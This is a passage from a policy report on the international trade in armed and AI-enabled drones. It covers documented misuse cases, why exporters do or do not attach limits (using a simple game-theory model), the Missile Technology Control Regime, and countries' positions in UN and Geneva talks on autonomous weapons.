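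Early on 7 January 2022 a drone bombed a school compound in Dedebit, in Tigray, where displaced people were sleeping in tents. It killed at least 57 people by the Egmont Institute's count and 59 by ProPublica's, most of them older people, women and children. The Washington Post matched fragments from the site to the MAM-L, a guided munition made by the Turkish company Roketsan for the TB2. The fragments are good evidence of the type of weapon, but they don't show what the crew believed it was looking at. ProPublica reported that by late February the UN had counted at least 304 civilians killed in air strikes, a figure that also includes attacks by other aircraft.

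Ethiopia denied targeting civilians, and both Ethiopia and Turkey denied reports that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against them. But a Turkish official told Crisis Group in early 2023 that Ankara had briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia in response to American criticism. This is the clearest sign that Turkey has ever penalised a drone customer, and it rests on one unnamed official, whose government had an interest in appearing responsible. Crisis Group did not report the dates or what Turkey had withheld. A pause in deliveries would have affected the drones already in use only if it had outlasted Ethiopia's stock of rockets.

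The strikes continued in another region, Amhara. ACLED, a conflict monitor cited by the Egmont Institute, attributes at least 669 deaths there to more than 70 drone strikes since 2023, though the figures are not broken down by make of drone. Relations with the seller, Baykar, did not suffer either. Ethiopia's army chief gave the company's chief executive a national honour for helping to build up the air force.

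### Iran gave up control of the Shahed

When Iran began exporting drones to Russia, Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, required it to get the Council's approval to export certain missiles and long-range drones. Britain, France and the United States argued in 2022 that this rule covered the Shahed drones Russia was using against Ukraine. Iran and Russia rejected the argument, and Russia, as a permanent member, could veto any penalty. The rule expired in October 2023 without ever being enforced.

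Iran hinted at a limit of its own in autumn 2022, when its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, said it would not remain indifferent if it turned out that Russia was using Iranian drones against Ukrainians. Investigators soon had plenty of proof. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, published photographs that matched wreckage in Ukraine to Iranian drones found in the Middle East. Iran did not announce that it would stop supplying Russia with drones.

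Iran instead helped Russia make the drones without Iranian supplies. Leaked documents that The Washington Post described in August 2023 set out a plan for a factory at Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, to make 6,000 of them by the summer of 2025. Iran would first send kits for assembly. The factory would then make its own airframes, and finally work with little Iranian help. Two years later a Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that about 90% of the production stages took place at Alabuga or elsewhere in Russia.

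Each stage removed something that Iran could have withheld. The early Shahed also gave Iran little technical leverage because it had no recognition model to maintain. Iran might have kept some control by holding back an essential part, but it was under sanctions and needed money, so it was poorly placed to insist. Iran's experience is a warning to Ukraine and Turkey, which are also licensing production abroad, although most of their partners have much smaller arms industries than Russia's.

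### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Four days of fighting followed. On 9 May an Indian military spokesperson, Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places the night before. She said initial forensic examination of the wreckage suggested the drones were Songars, made by the Turkish company Asisguard.

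Songars are small multi-rotor drones that can carry a machine gun. Their maker lists a range of only a few kilometres, so crews would have had to launch them from close to the border. That is possible, but the short range makes it unlikely that all of the several hundred drones were Songars. Qureshi said that the probable aim was to test India's air defences and gather intelligence, which cheaper unarmed drones could also do. Pakistan denied the attacks that India had reported that night. In late April, Turkey had already denied flying weapons to Pakistan during the crisis. Songar wreckage would not prove a recent shipment, because Pakistan could have bought the drones earlier.

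The fighting did not test any known Turkish limit. Turkey has never said that Pakistan promised not to use its drones against India, and President Erdoğan publicly supported Pakistan. The penalty came from India, which on 15 May withdrew the security clearance of Çelebi, a Turkish company that handled baggage and cargo at Indian airports. Indian traders and travel agents also organised boycotts of Turkish goods and holidays. Çelebi had not sold Pakistan any weapons. A drone sale can thus hurt Turkish firms in other industries, and Ankara may take this into account when it next sells to one side of a rivalry.

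Israel was in much the same position. Pakistan said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 of Israel's Harop munitions and that the attacks had killed a civilian. India said it had hit air-defence radars, the kind of target the Harop was built for, including one at Lahore. The two armies' counts of drones launched and destroyed remain unverified. Israel's ambassador in Delhi endorsed India's right to defend itself, and neither seller distanced itself from its customer. Buyers could reasonably conclude that a friendly supplier will not interfere in a war between states.

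### Sudan: one war, many suppliers

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The UN arms embargo covers only the western region of Darfur, so governments can arm the army elsewhere without breaching it. The Egmont Institute reports that the army has received Iranian Mohajer-6 drones by air and Turkish TB2s through Egypt.

In March 2025 The Washington Post described leaked papers that pointed to a more direct sale. They included an end-user certificate and a contract of about $120 million, dated November 2023, between Baykar and the Sudanese army's procurement agency, which the United States had placed under sanctions five months earlier. If the documents are genuine, the army named on the certificate was the one that received the drones, so this was not the usual failure, in which weapons are diverted to someone else. The Turkish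 government could have stopped the sale by refusing a licence.

The RSF obtained its drones less openly. The Egmont Institute describes alleged supply routes through Chad and Libya, with the Emirates as the main backer. The drones included Chinese-made attack drones and Serbian-made quadcopters that drop mortar rounds. The Emirates denies arming the RSF. ICTJ's *Libya Fueled War in Sudan with Colombian Mercenaries and Equipment* (2026) reports that the UN's Libya panel found that one of Haftar's battalions had helped move weapons, fuel and Colombian mercenaries across the border to the RSF. Gomati told Reuters that Haftar might use his new Turkish drones to protect these supply lines, although Haftar denies supporting the RSF. Turkish drones could then be helping both sides of the war, since Turkey also sold them to Sudan's army.

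Diversion is easier to prove when munitions are clearly marked. France 24 traced mortar rounds found in a convoy in Darfur to a Bulgarian factory. Bulgaria had licensed their sale to the Emirates and said it had not approved any re-export. The RSF's quadcopters may have taken a similar route from Serbia, but the Egmont Institute does not identify who bought them.

Drone strikes in Sudan have killed many civilians. ACLED attributes at least 2,200 deaths to the strikes, about 80% of them in 2025. In one attack, RSF drones killed at least 57 people at a shelter in El Fasher. Few published accounts identify both the drone and its original seller, so it is hard to say which exporter's conditions, if any, the attackers broke.

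An incident near the border between Algeria and Mali bears more directly on geofences. On the night of 31 March 2025, Algeria shot down a Malian Akinci drone. Algeria said the drone had entered its airspace by about two kilometres, while Mali said the wreckage lay well inside Malian territory. Both countries buy Turkish drones, so Turkey had good reason to keep one customer's aircraft out of the other's airspace. If Algeria's account is right, the drone either had no geofence along that border or had one that did not work. If Mali's account is right, the incident does not show whether the drone had a working geofence.

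### What exporters have done about misuse

There seems to be no documented case of an exporter remotely disabling a delivered drone or munition, or withholding a software update, because of how the buyer used the weapon. But the investigators in these wars mostly traced shipments and wreckage, so they might not have noticed a missing update.

Exporters have more often stopped deliveries. Canada cancelled its permits for drone cameras after the cameras turned up in Azerbaijan's war, and Turkey may have paused its sales to Ethiopia. Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The ban held up German parts for fighter jets that Britain was supplying and maintaining, and Britain's foreign secretary complained to Berlin within months. The ban therefore affected jets already in service, but Germany imposed it because of a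 murder that had nothing to do with them.

The closest case involving a loitering munition comes from Israel. In August 2017 its defence ministry suspended the Israeli company Aeronautics' licence to export the Orbiter 1K to a foreign customer, which the Israeli press identified as Azerbaijan. According to a complaint to the ministry, Azerbaijani officials had asked the company's visiting staff to demonstrate the weapon on an Armenian position. Two operators refused, and more senior employees took over. Armenia reported two soldiers lightly wounded. The ministry let the sale, worth about $20 million, resume in early 2019. Prosecutors later brought charges. The ministry acted quickly, but against an Israeli company that it could prosecute. The customer received its weapons after a delay of about eighteen months.

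Some sellers of surveillance software have gone further and cut off customers. In February 2025 the Israeli company Cellebrite, whose tools extract data from phones, stopped some Serbian customers from using its products after Amnesty International reported that the police had used them against journalists and activists. At about the same time the Israeli-founded spyware maker Paragon ended its contracts with Italy, after WhatsApp warned people there that Paragon's software had targeted their phones. Both products need continuing service, and in both cases outsiders had exposed the misuse. Sellers of command software could also cut off an army, but would find it harder during a war, when the customer could argue that losing the software would get soldiers killed.

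According to Crisis Group, exporters can monitor how buyers use their weapons and cancel future sales, but they rarely act because powerful commercial, institutional and political interests often stand in the way. Some Turkish officials also acknowledged to its researchers that controlling a weapon is difficult, if not impossible, once the buyer has it.

### Why failures are easier to see

All these cases come from wars, and most are known because something went wrong. A drone strike leaves fragments and witnesses, while a refused sale leaves at most a letter in a ministry's files, and a quiet warning may leave nothing. Suppose that last year Turkey turned down ten governments, persuaded two customers to call off attacks, and sold drones to one army that then bombed a market. The public would know only about the bombing, which would not show that Turkish limits fail every time.

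The same bias affects the search for kill switches. Suppose that each secret intervention by a seller had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none had become public would be about 35% after ten interventions and 0.5% after fifty. The lack of public reports so far is therefore weak evidence against a few secret uses and much stronger evidence against routine ones. The 10% is only a guess, and the true figure could well be higher, because a buyer whose drones suddenly stopped working would have a reason to complain to other customers.

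Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. Strikes in places reporters cannot reach may never be recorded, and investigators cannot always identify the weapon used in those that are. In December 2023 a Nigerian military strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering. Crisis Group noted reports that the drone was Turkish but could not verify them. Officials also have reason to exaggerate their unpublicized successes, because nobody can check a warning that left no record.

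Governments could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by publishing their refusals of export licences. The EU's annual report on arms exports gives the number of licences member states denied, by destination and by the criterion they applied. Turkey and the Emirates publish nothing comparable for drones.

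## Why do some sellers attach limits, and could they agree on common ones?

Sellers attach limits mainly to protect themselves. They find it hard to agree on common ones because a rival can sell to the customers they turn away. A simple game with invented numbers shows when sellers keep their limits despite competition.

### Two sellers and a market worth 100

Suppose two countries sell similar drones in a market worth 100, and each decides whether to attach limits, which buyers dislike. If both attach limits, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one does, every buyer goes to the other. Selling without limits also harms the seller, because some buyers will misuse the drones. For example, a drone may reach the seller's enemies, or an ally may complain. A seller that takes the whole market suffers a harm of c. If both sell without limits, each sells half as much and suffers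 half of c.

Suppose c is 15. If both sellers keep their limits, each earns 50. If only one drops its limits, it earns 100 minus 15, or 85, and its rival earns nothing. The rival then does better by dropping its limits too, which leaves each seller with 42.5 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

A higher c changes the outcome. In the table, an outcome is stable if neither seller can gain by changing its own terms.

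| Cost of misuse (c) | Both keep limits | Only one drops limits | Both drop limits | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 each | 85 for that seller, 0 for its rival | 42.5 each | Both drop limits |
| 60 | 50 each | 40 for that seller, 0 for its rival | 20 each | Both keep limits, or both drop them |
| 110 | 50 each | −10 for that seller, 0 for its rival | −5 each | Both keep limits |

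Once c is above 50, a seller has no reason to drop its limits first. But if c is 60 and the rival has already dropped its limits, a seller earns 20 by doing the same and nothing by keeping its own. Two such sellers would both keep their limits if each trusted the other to, so even an agreement without penalties could help. If c is 15, each would want to break the agreement as soon as it signed.

New sellers make limits harder to keep, even if they are no more reckless than the old ones. Ten sellers with the same limits would split a market worth 100 and earn 10 each, and any one of them could take the whole market by dropping its limits. The limits would hold only if a seller's other losses from dropping them, c, were above 90.

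### Harm to the seller and harm to others

The term c includes only the damage the seller itself suffers. Suppose misuse does 60 units of damage, of which 45 falls on villagers in a third country and 15 on the seller. A seller that counted all 60 would have no reason to drop its limits first, but one that counts only its own 15 is back in the prisoner's dilemma. The game therefore predicts that sellers will guard against harm to themselves more readily than against harm to others.

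Much of the evidence suggests that sellers attach limits to protect themselves. Most of Ukraine's published grounds for refusing a sale protect Ukraine. The Turkish official İsmail Demir hinted at controls in exported drones to reassure the Turkish public. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Washington has kept large drones from Ukraine for fear that an enemy could get hold of the technology.

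In four cases that seem to contradict the prediction, harm to others began to hurt the seller's own interests once someone whose opinion mattered to the seller had objected. Canada cancelled its camera export permits over Azerbaijan's war, though the war did not endanger Canada, and Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia over the murder of a journalist. Both governments answer to parliaments, newspapers and campaign groups that can damage a minister politically over a death abroad. Turkey's reported pause in sales to Ethiopia followed American criticism, and Israel tightened its terms for spyware after press reports of abuse. Switzerland relaxed its re-export rule after its arms makers had lost sales, which also fits the game.

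The evidence is biased, however, because officials like to tell their own citizens about limits that protect them, while any clauses that protect foreign civilians are in confidential contracts. Self-protective limits may therefore look more common than they are.

### Buyers who do not simply choose the loosest terms

The game assumes that every buyer leaves a seller with limits, but real buyers also care about quality, price and politics. Suppose that buyers worth 45 of the 100 stay with the seller that keeps its limits. With c at 15 for the whole market, a seller that drops its limits alone now sells 55, bears a misuse cost of about 8 and earns about 47, which is less than the 50 it had. If it does drop them, its rival earns 45 by keeping its limits and 42.5 by dropping them too. Both sellers therefore do better to keep their limits, even without an agreement.

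Saudi Arabia is one such buyer. It bought Chinese drones when it could not get American ones, and later bought Turkish ones. Yet in spring 2025 it asked for more than 100 American MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). American drones come with more conditions than most. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), buyers of the largest models must periodically consult the US government about how they use them, and American officials monitor the use of exported drones.

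Compatibility is one reason to accept such terms. Mitchell Institute (2020), a US air-power think tank that campaigns for more drone exports, describes an American drone operator who had to take over tracking a truck from an ally with a different type of drone. The two systems could not exchange data, so the ally read out coordinates over the phone, and the American could not find the truck in city traffic. When a partner's system was compatible, the same operator could point the camera at the target with a double click.

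Buyers also want a supplier that will still deliver in a war, so unpredictable limits can put them off. A buyer can plan around a contract that forbids resale or a map boundary it knows about, but not around a foreign minister who may later stop deliveries because the war has become embarrassing. Buyers may even welcome some limits, such as the password step on South Korea's gun turret.

Reputation matters more if the sellers meet again every year. In the game with c at 15, a seller that drops its limits gains 35 in the first year. If its rival follows, both then earn 42.5 a year instead of 50, so the first seller would lose its gain in almost five years. That later loss may matter to a family company that plans to sell drones for decades, but not to a government that expects to be in office for two more years.

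A seller also has to notice that a rival has broken the agreed limits before it can retaliate. Exporters keep end-user certificates confidential, so a seller that loses a contract cannot easily tell whether the winner offered looser terms, a lower price or faster delivery.

Hidden limits make this worse, because buyers cannot avoid a control they do not know about or demand a discount for it. Suppose both sellers have dropped their open limits and earn 42.5 each. One then secretly programs its drones not to enter the seller's own territory, which cuts its losses from misuse from 7.5 to 2.5 and raises its earnings to 47.5. If discovery would cost it half its sales, or 25, the hidden limit pays off on average only if the chance of discovery is below about one in five.

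A seller cannot earn a reputation for protecting foreign civilians with a limit nobody knows about, so hidden limits are likely to protect mainly the seller. They also hurt honest exporters, because a buyer that cannot inspect the software may suspect every seller.

A customer's war harms a seller that wants influence more than one that wants profit. An agreement on common limits would have to suit both kinds of seller.

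### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Supplier clubs are groups of exporting states that agree on common rules for what they sell and to whom. The most important one for large drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its website describes it as an informal political understanding without legally binding obligations. It now has 35 members, which make all decisions by consensus, and it has no secretariat or system for checking compliance.

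The strictest rules cover what the regime calls Category I, which includes complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. A simple early nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg. Members start from a "strong presumption of denial", rarely approve Category I exports, and must never export a factory that makes these rockets or drones. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 km, whatever they carry. Members must license these too, but have much more freedom to approve them.

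If a member does approve the export of a Category I drone, the guidelines call for a binding promise from the buyer's government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the buyer may not pass on the item, or any "replicas" or "derivatives" of it, without the seller's consent. This is broader than the promise Canada obtained for its cameras, and it would also cover a foreign copy of the drone.

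The MTCR also has a "no-undercut" policy that addresses the problem in the game. When one member has refused a sale and told the others, they must consult it before considering the same export. This is supposed to stop a buyer from taking its refused order to another member. But members only have to consult, and the policy doesn't cover sellers outside the MTCR.

Several important middle-power exporters belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Germany was a founder, and Turkey joined in 1997, Ukraine in 1998, South Korea in 2001 and India in 2016. Russia is also a member, but Israel, Iran and the United Arab Emirates are not. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that Israel follows the guidelines anyway, although the MTCR lists only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as non-members that formally adhere to them. China promised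 in 1992 to follow the guidelines and later applied to join, but existing members had doubts about its export record and the application stalled.

The regime's thresholds are based on size and range, so they have little to do with autonomy. The table applies them to six weapons, using published specifications.

| Weapon | Carries 500 kg? | Flies 300 km one way? | Where it seems to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
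| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | Yes | Yes | Category I |
| Akinci (Turkey) | Yes | Yes | Category I |
| TB2 (Turkey) | No | Yes | Category II |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | No | Yes | Category II |
| HX-2 (Germany) | No | No | Below both thresholds |
| Kargu (Turkey) | No | No | Below both thresholds |

The MTCR's rules on complete drones barely affect the two weapons at the bottom, which come closest to choosing their own targets. The rules are strictest for the MQ-9 and the Akinci, whose crews fly them from the ground.

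The Akinci also shows how little membership may bind a state. If the drone is in Category I, as its specifications suggest, its export contracts with 16 countries go well beyond the rare sales the club allows. Turkey has not publicly explained how it classifies the drone. The Congressional Research Service names the United States as a Category I exporter and says press and expert reports also name China and the Emirates, but it does not mention Turkey. An Emirati official told the service in 2018 that the country neither makes nor exports such drones.

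### American restraint and the sales that went elsewhere

For years Washington applied the presumption of denial strictly to exports of its own armed drones. The Congressional Research Service lists only France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom as buyers of American Category I drones. Jordan, a close partner, asked for American drones for years without success, and in May 2018 it displayed Chinese ones at a defence exhibition in Amman. The Mitchell Institute names Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as other American partners that bought from China, followed by Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia.

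Besides selling aircraft, China had a project for a production line in Saudi Arabia that could build up to 300 Wing Loong II drones, according to *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones* (Orozobekova and Finaud, 2020). A full member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) would have had to consider whether the line broke the ban on exporting Category I factories. The paper reports that China considers the regime suited to missiles but not to armed drones.

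Turkey's gains are harder to attribute to the MTCR. Although *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) groups Turkey with China as a seller without American scruples, Turkey could export the TB2 without breaking the MTCR's rules, because the drone carries far less than the 500 kg threshold. Baykar may even have benefited from that threshold, since its smaller aircraft was good enough for most buyers.

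*The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) puts Turkey's share of the global military drone market at 65%. In SIPRI's arms transfer database, Turkey made 42 of 294 drone transfers between 2001 and 2023, or 14%. The lower figure includes unarmed drones and many years before the TB2 was on sale, which probably explains most of the gap.

This history only partly fits the game, in which a restrained seller loses its market to unrestrained ones, because Chinese drones were also much cheaper than American ones. The MTCR did not compel American restraint, since its guidelines leave the final decision to each government. The Obama administration had its own reasons for caution, including fear that customers would turn the drones on their own citizens or erode Israel's military advantage. Some of the lost customers were not satisfied with the Chinese drones they bought,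 and Jordan put its own up for sale in 2019.

### Washington rereads the rules

The United States first tried to change the rules by agreement. In 2017 it gave the other members a paper on relaxing drone exports, and in March 2018 it proposed treating some slower drones as Category II. It revised the proposal several times, but the members still had not agreed after two years of talks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*.

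On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the idea unilaterally, announcing that it would treat selected Category I drones that cannot fly faster than 800 km/h as if they were in Category II, to overcome the presumption of denial. The speed limit separated drones like the MQ-9 from cruise missiles, which are usually faster. The Biden administration kept this policy. In January 2025 it allowed more flexibility for Category I exports, but still ruled out transfers of production facilities.

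The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone requests case by case, much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become the main drone provider "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". By this reasoning, a seller loosens its terms because its rivals have already done so, even though Turkey belongs to the same export-control group as the United States.

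The American change has a serious argument behind it. The MTCR excludes crewed aircraft, so a member can sell an F-16, which carries several tonnes of bombs, without a presumption of denial, while a slow propeller-driven drone faces one. The Mitchell Institute calls this difference a leftover from the Cold War. The usual reply is that a hostile state could convert a drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have worried about this for at least 25 years, and that RAND reports in 2014 and 2018 played the risk down.

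Relaxing the rules for drones may matter more for the precedent it sets than for the drones themselves. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that it could make it easier to relax the rules later for conventionally armed missiles. A member that reinterprets a rule for its own convenience also loses some of its authority to complain when Turkey does the same with the Akinci. Dent and Rumley support the American change, but they say that being able to compete with China is not a strategy in itself, and they want Washington to pair the change with updated non-proliferation standards and strong safeguards.

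The United States continued to loosen its export controls in 2026. From 13 August, drones outside the munitions list that can fly for less than three hours (previously 30 minutes) and less than 300 km no longer need a licence for most destinations, if they contain no sensitive cameras or navigation equipment. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that buyers can now get such drones worldwide. The tighter controls at 300 km and 500 kg remain.

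China revised its own rules two months later. Exporters need licences for certain drones, autopilots and engines from 18 November, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the new rules also use a figure of three hours' endurance. The two largest powers arrived at the same number without a shared export-control group for drones. However, both governments were partly adjusting to products that had become ordinary, and it is easier to agree to stop controlling what everyone can buy than to agree on limits for other products.

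### The declaration of 2016

The Obama administration tried to build a broader agreement. On 5 October 2016 the United States and 44 other countries published a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. The signatories recognised that the laws of war and human rights law apply to armed drones, committed to exporting them responsibly, and encouraged governments to report their exports voluntarily. The number of signatories later rose to 53.

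Most of the commercially important countries did not sign the declaration on armed drone exports. Israel, Russia, China and India were absent, according to AINonline's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016), as were France and the Emirates, according to Jensen (2016), *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*. JD Supra's *Armed Drone Export Control Update* lists the first signatories, who included South Korea, Ukraine, Germany, Poland and Serbia, but not Turkey. Apart from the United States, hardly any of the signatories were then selling armed drones, so they gave up little by signing.

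The declaration was supposed to lead to more detailed standards. A group of states led by the United States was drafting them in 2017, according to Article 36's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative*, but they too would have been only politically binding. Civil society groups found the original principles weak and vague, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX called for a legally binding instrument in *Global Ambitions for Armed Drones*. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg criticised the declaration from the opposite side, arguing in Lawfare that it would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might hurt American exports.

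No binding standard followed, chiefly because the United States, which had sponsored the effort, changed its policy. Orozobekova and Finaud found no real follow-up after Obama left office, and in April 2018 the Trump administration adopted a policy of selling more drones. Without the United States, the remaining signatories had neither the market share nor much reason to continue. Even under a binding agreement, Israel, China and Turkey could have kept selling under their own rules, and the signatories alone would have lost orders, as the game predicts.

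The Biden administration could have revived the effort but kept the looser export policy of 2020. By then more countries were making armed drones, so any agreement would have needed more signatories than in 2016 to cover the same share of the market.

### Why nuclear suppliers have an easier task

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has shown that rival exporters can keep common rules for a long time. Formed in 1975, it coordinates exports of nuclear equipment, materials and technology, and both Russia and China are members. The most important goods it covers are few and easy to identify. Few firms can build reactors or uranium enrichment machines, a reactor takes years to install, and international inspectors visit many of the sites where such equipment ends up. A large sale that broke the rules would probably be noticed.

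Misuse would also do the seller more harm, because a nuclear-armed neighbour threatens it directly. In the game, c is far above 50 for most members. Even so, members have sometimes put commercial and strategic interests first. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition, that a buyer accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which does not meet that condition either.

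AI-enabled weapons are nearly the opposite. Hundreds of firms can make a small attack drone from ordinary commercial parts, and nobody can tell from the outside what its software is allowed to do. When someone misuses such a drone, the victims are usually far from the seller.

### What a club of drone exporters could agree on

The existing export-control groups are poorly suited to writing new rules for drones. Russia belongs to the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and has used the consensus rule in all three to veto additions to their control lists, according to a June 2026 analysis by SIPRI. The United States has lost interest in the groups, and in March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

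Governments have partly worked around the vetoes. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that when Russia blocked several additions to the Wassenaar list, a growing number of states and the EU adopted those controls in their own laws, including controls on quantum computers, advanced chips and 3D printing. Turkey, South Korea, Ukraine and Germany could do the same for drones by each writing an identical condition into their export rules, without needing Russia's agreement or waiting for the treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

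Bringing in every seller that matters would be harder. Israel, the United States and Turkey made 225 (77%) of the 294 drone transfers in SIPRI's database between 2001 and 2023, so a club of those three could have covered most of the trade. China and Iran made only 50, but in the game a single outside seller can defeat the club's limits if it has enough factories to supply every buyer the club turns away, and China does. SIPRI suggests that existing MTCR members review China's application to join, though it expects this to be difficult.

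Agreement depends as much on which limit sellers choose as on which sellers take part. Exporters already want buyers to ask before reselling, so a common rule on re-export would change little for them. A common rule that sellers must be able to disable their drones would probably drive buyers to China. A rule that an operator must approve each target falls between these two. Sellers have little reason to protect the people it would protect, but they might lose few sales by adopting it, since most buyers of today's drones already have a person choose the target. They would lose more sales as jamming spreads and buyers ask for drones that can fight without a link, so exporters would find the rule easier to agree on now than in a few years.

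Sellers would still need a way to check whether the others were complying. They could publish the standard text of their end-user certificates, which would let each exporter compare its terms with its rivals' without revealing customers' secrets. They could also tell one another about refused sales, as MTCR members already do. Neither step would reveal a hidden software mode, or an update after delivery that removed the need for an operator's approval. Exporters would have to let an outside engineer examine the software to find these, which Turkey, for one, would probably resist.

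## Does the spread of exporters help or hinder international agreements on AI?

The spread of exporters has so far done little to help or hinder agreements on AI, because Russia and the United States have blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons without the help of newer exporters. The newer exporters disagree about binding rules. Ukraine is open to them, Israel rejects them, and Turkey, South Korea, France and Germany prefer commitments without legal force. Their choices will matter more if the largest powers ever agree, because an agreement between the United States and China would leave out most of the countries that now sell armed drones.

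### Where nine exporters stand

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes record each government's position. In December 2025, 164 states voted in favour, six against and seven abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Assembly asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

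In February 2023, the United States launched a voluntary agreement outside the UN, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states have endorsed. They promise to review AI weapons for legality, test them rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but none of these commitments deals with exports.

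In the same year, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its agreement, Pathways to Action. More than 60 had signed the previous summit's document.

| Exporter | UN vote, December 2025 | Political Declaration | REAIM summit in Spain, 2026 | Position in the Geneva treaty talks |
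|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Abstained | Endorsed | Not among the signatories named in the press | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Israel | Against | Endorsed | Did not sign | Opposed binding rules |
| Ukraine | In favour or absent | Endorsed | Signed | Open to a new protocol |
| South Korea | In favour or absent | Endorsed | Signed | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| India | In favour or absent | Not endorsed | Not among the signatories named in the press | Has called a treaty premature |
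| Iran | Abstained | Not endorsed | Not among the signatories named in the press | Open to a new protocol |
| United Arab Emirates | In favour or absent | Not endorsed | Not among the signatories named in the press | No prominent position |
| France | In favour or absent | Endorsed | Signed | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Germany | In favour or absent | Endorsed | Signed | Preferred a non-binding agreement |

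The UN's account of the vote names only the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, and 16 of the 193 members did not vote. Most of the entries on Geneva come from a Guardian report, as summarised by the news site Bot Mutiny in *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). According to the same account, European and NATO states were generally willing to consider a new protocol. This fits poorly with the positions listed for France, Germany and Turkey, and some of these three may have been less firmly opposed than the table suggests.

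South Korea, France and Germany have endorsed voluntary promises but do not want a law. Israel endorsed the declaration the United States wrote and rejected the rest. Endorsing the declaration did not oblige any of these governments to refuse a sale, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on their exports.

Some countries have changed their votes on autonomous weapons. When a committee of the Assembly first voted on the issue in 2023, India voted against, and Turkey, Iran, Israel and the Emirates abstained, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2024 India, Ukraine, Turkey, Iran and Israel abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. A year later, of the nine, only Turkey and Iran still abstained, and total abstentions had fallen from 15 to seven. Israel voted against that year, as did the United States for the first time.

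This looks like growing agreement, but the text had also become milder. The 2024 resolution led to consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The next resolution only encouraged "further exchanges", which disappointed Stop Killer Robots (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). India may have moved towards the resolution partly because the text had come closer to its own position. Support has since grown again, from 156 states at the committee stage in November 2025 to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

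None of the nine exporters was among the 31 sponsors of the 2025 resolution. The sponsors included Armenia, whose forces Azerbaijan had attacked with Israeli and Turkish drones. They wrote that autonomous weapons might spread, "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", which exporters' re-export rules are supposed to prevent. Austria led the group, although the wreckage of Turkey's TB2 drones contained Austrian engines.

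Positions also depend on which weapons a rule would cover. On the same day in 2025, the Assembly voted by 167 to five to continue discussing military AI in general. Israel voted against and Iran abstained, but Turkey did neither. A resolution on AI in nuclear command systems had much less support, with 118 states in favour, nine against and 44 abstaining. The Assembly asked for human control over those systems, partly because false or corrupted data could mislead an AI that advises on a nuclear launch. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts, including former military officials, have warned of this danger. France did not oppose the resolution on autonomous weapons, but it voted against the nuclear one, which concerned its own forces.

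### How the Geneva talks ended

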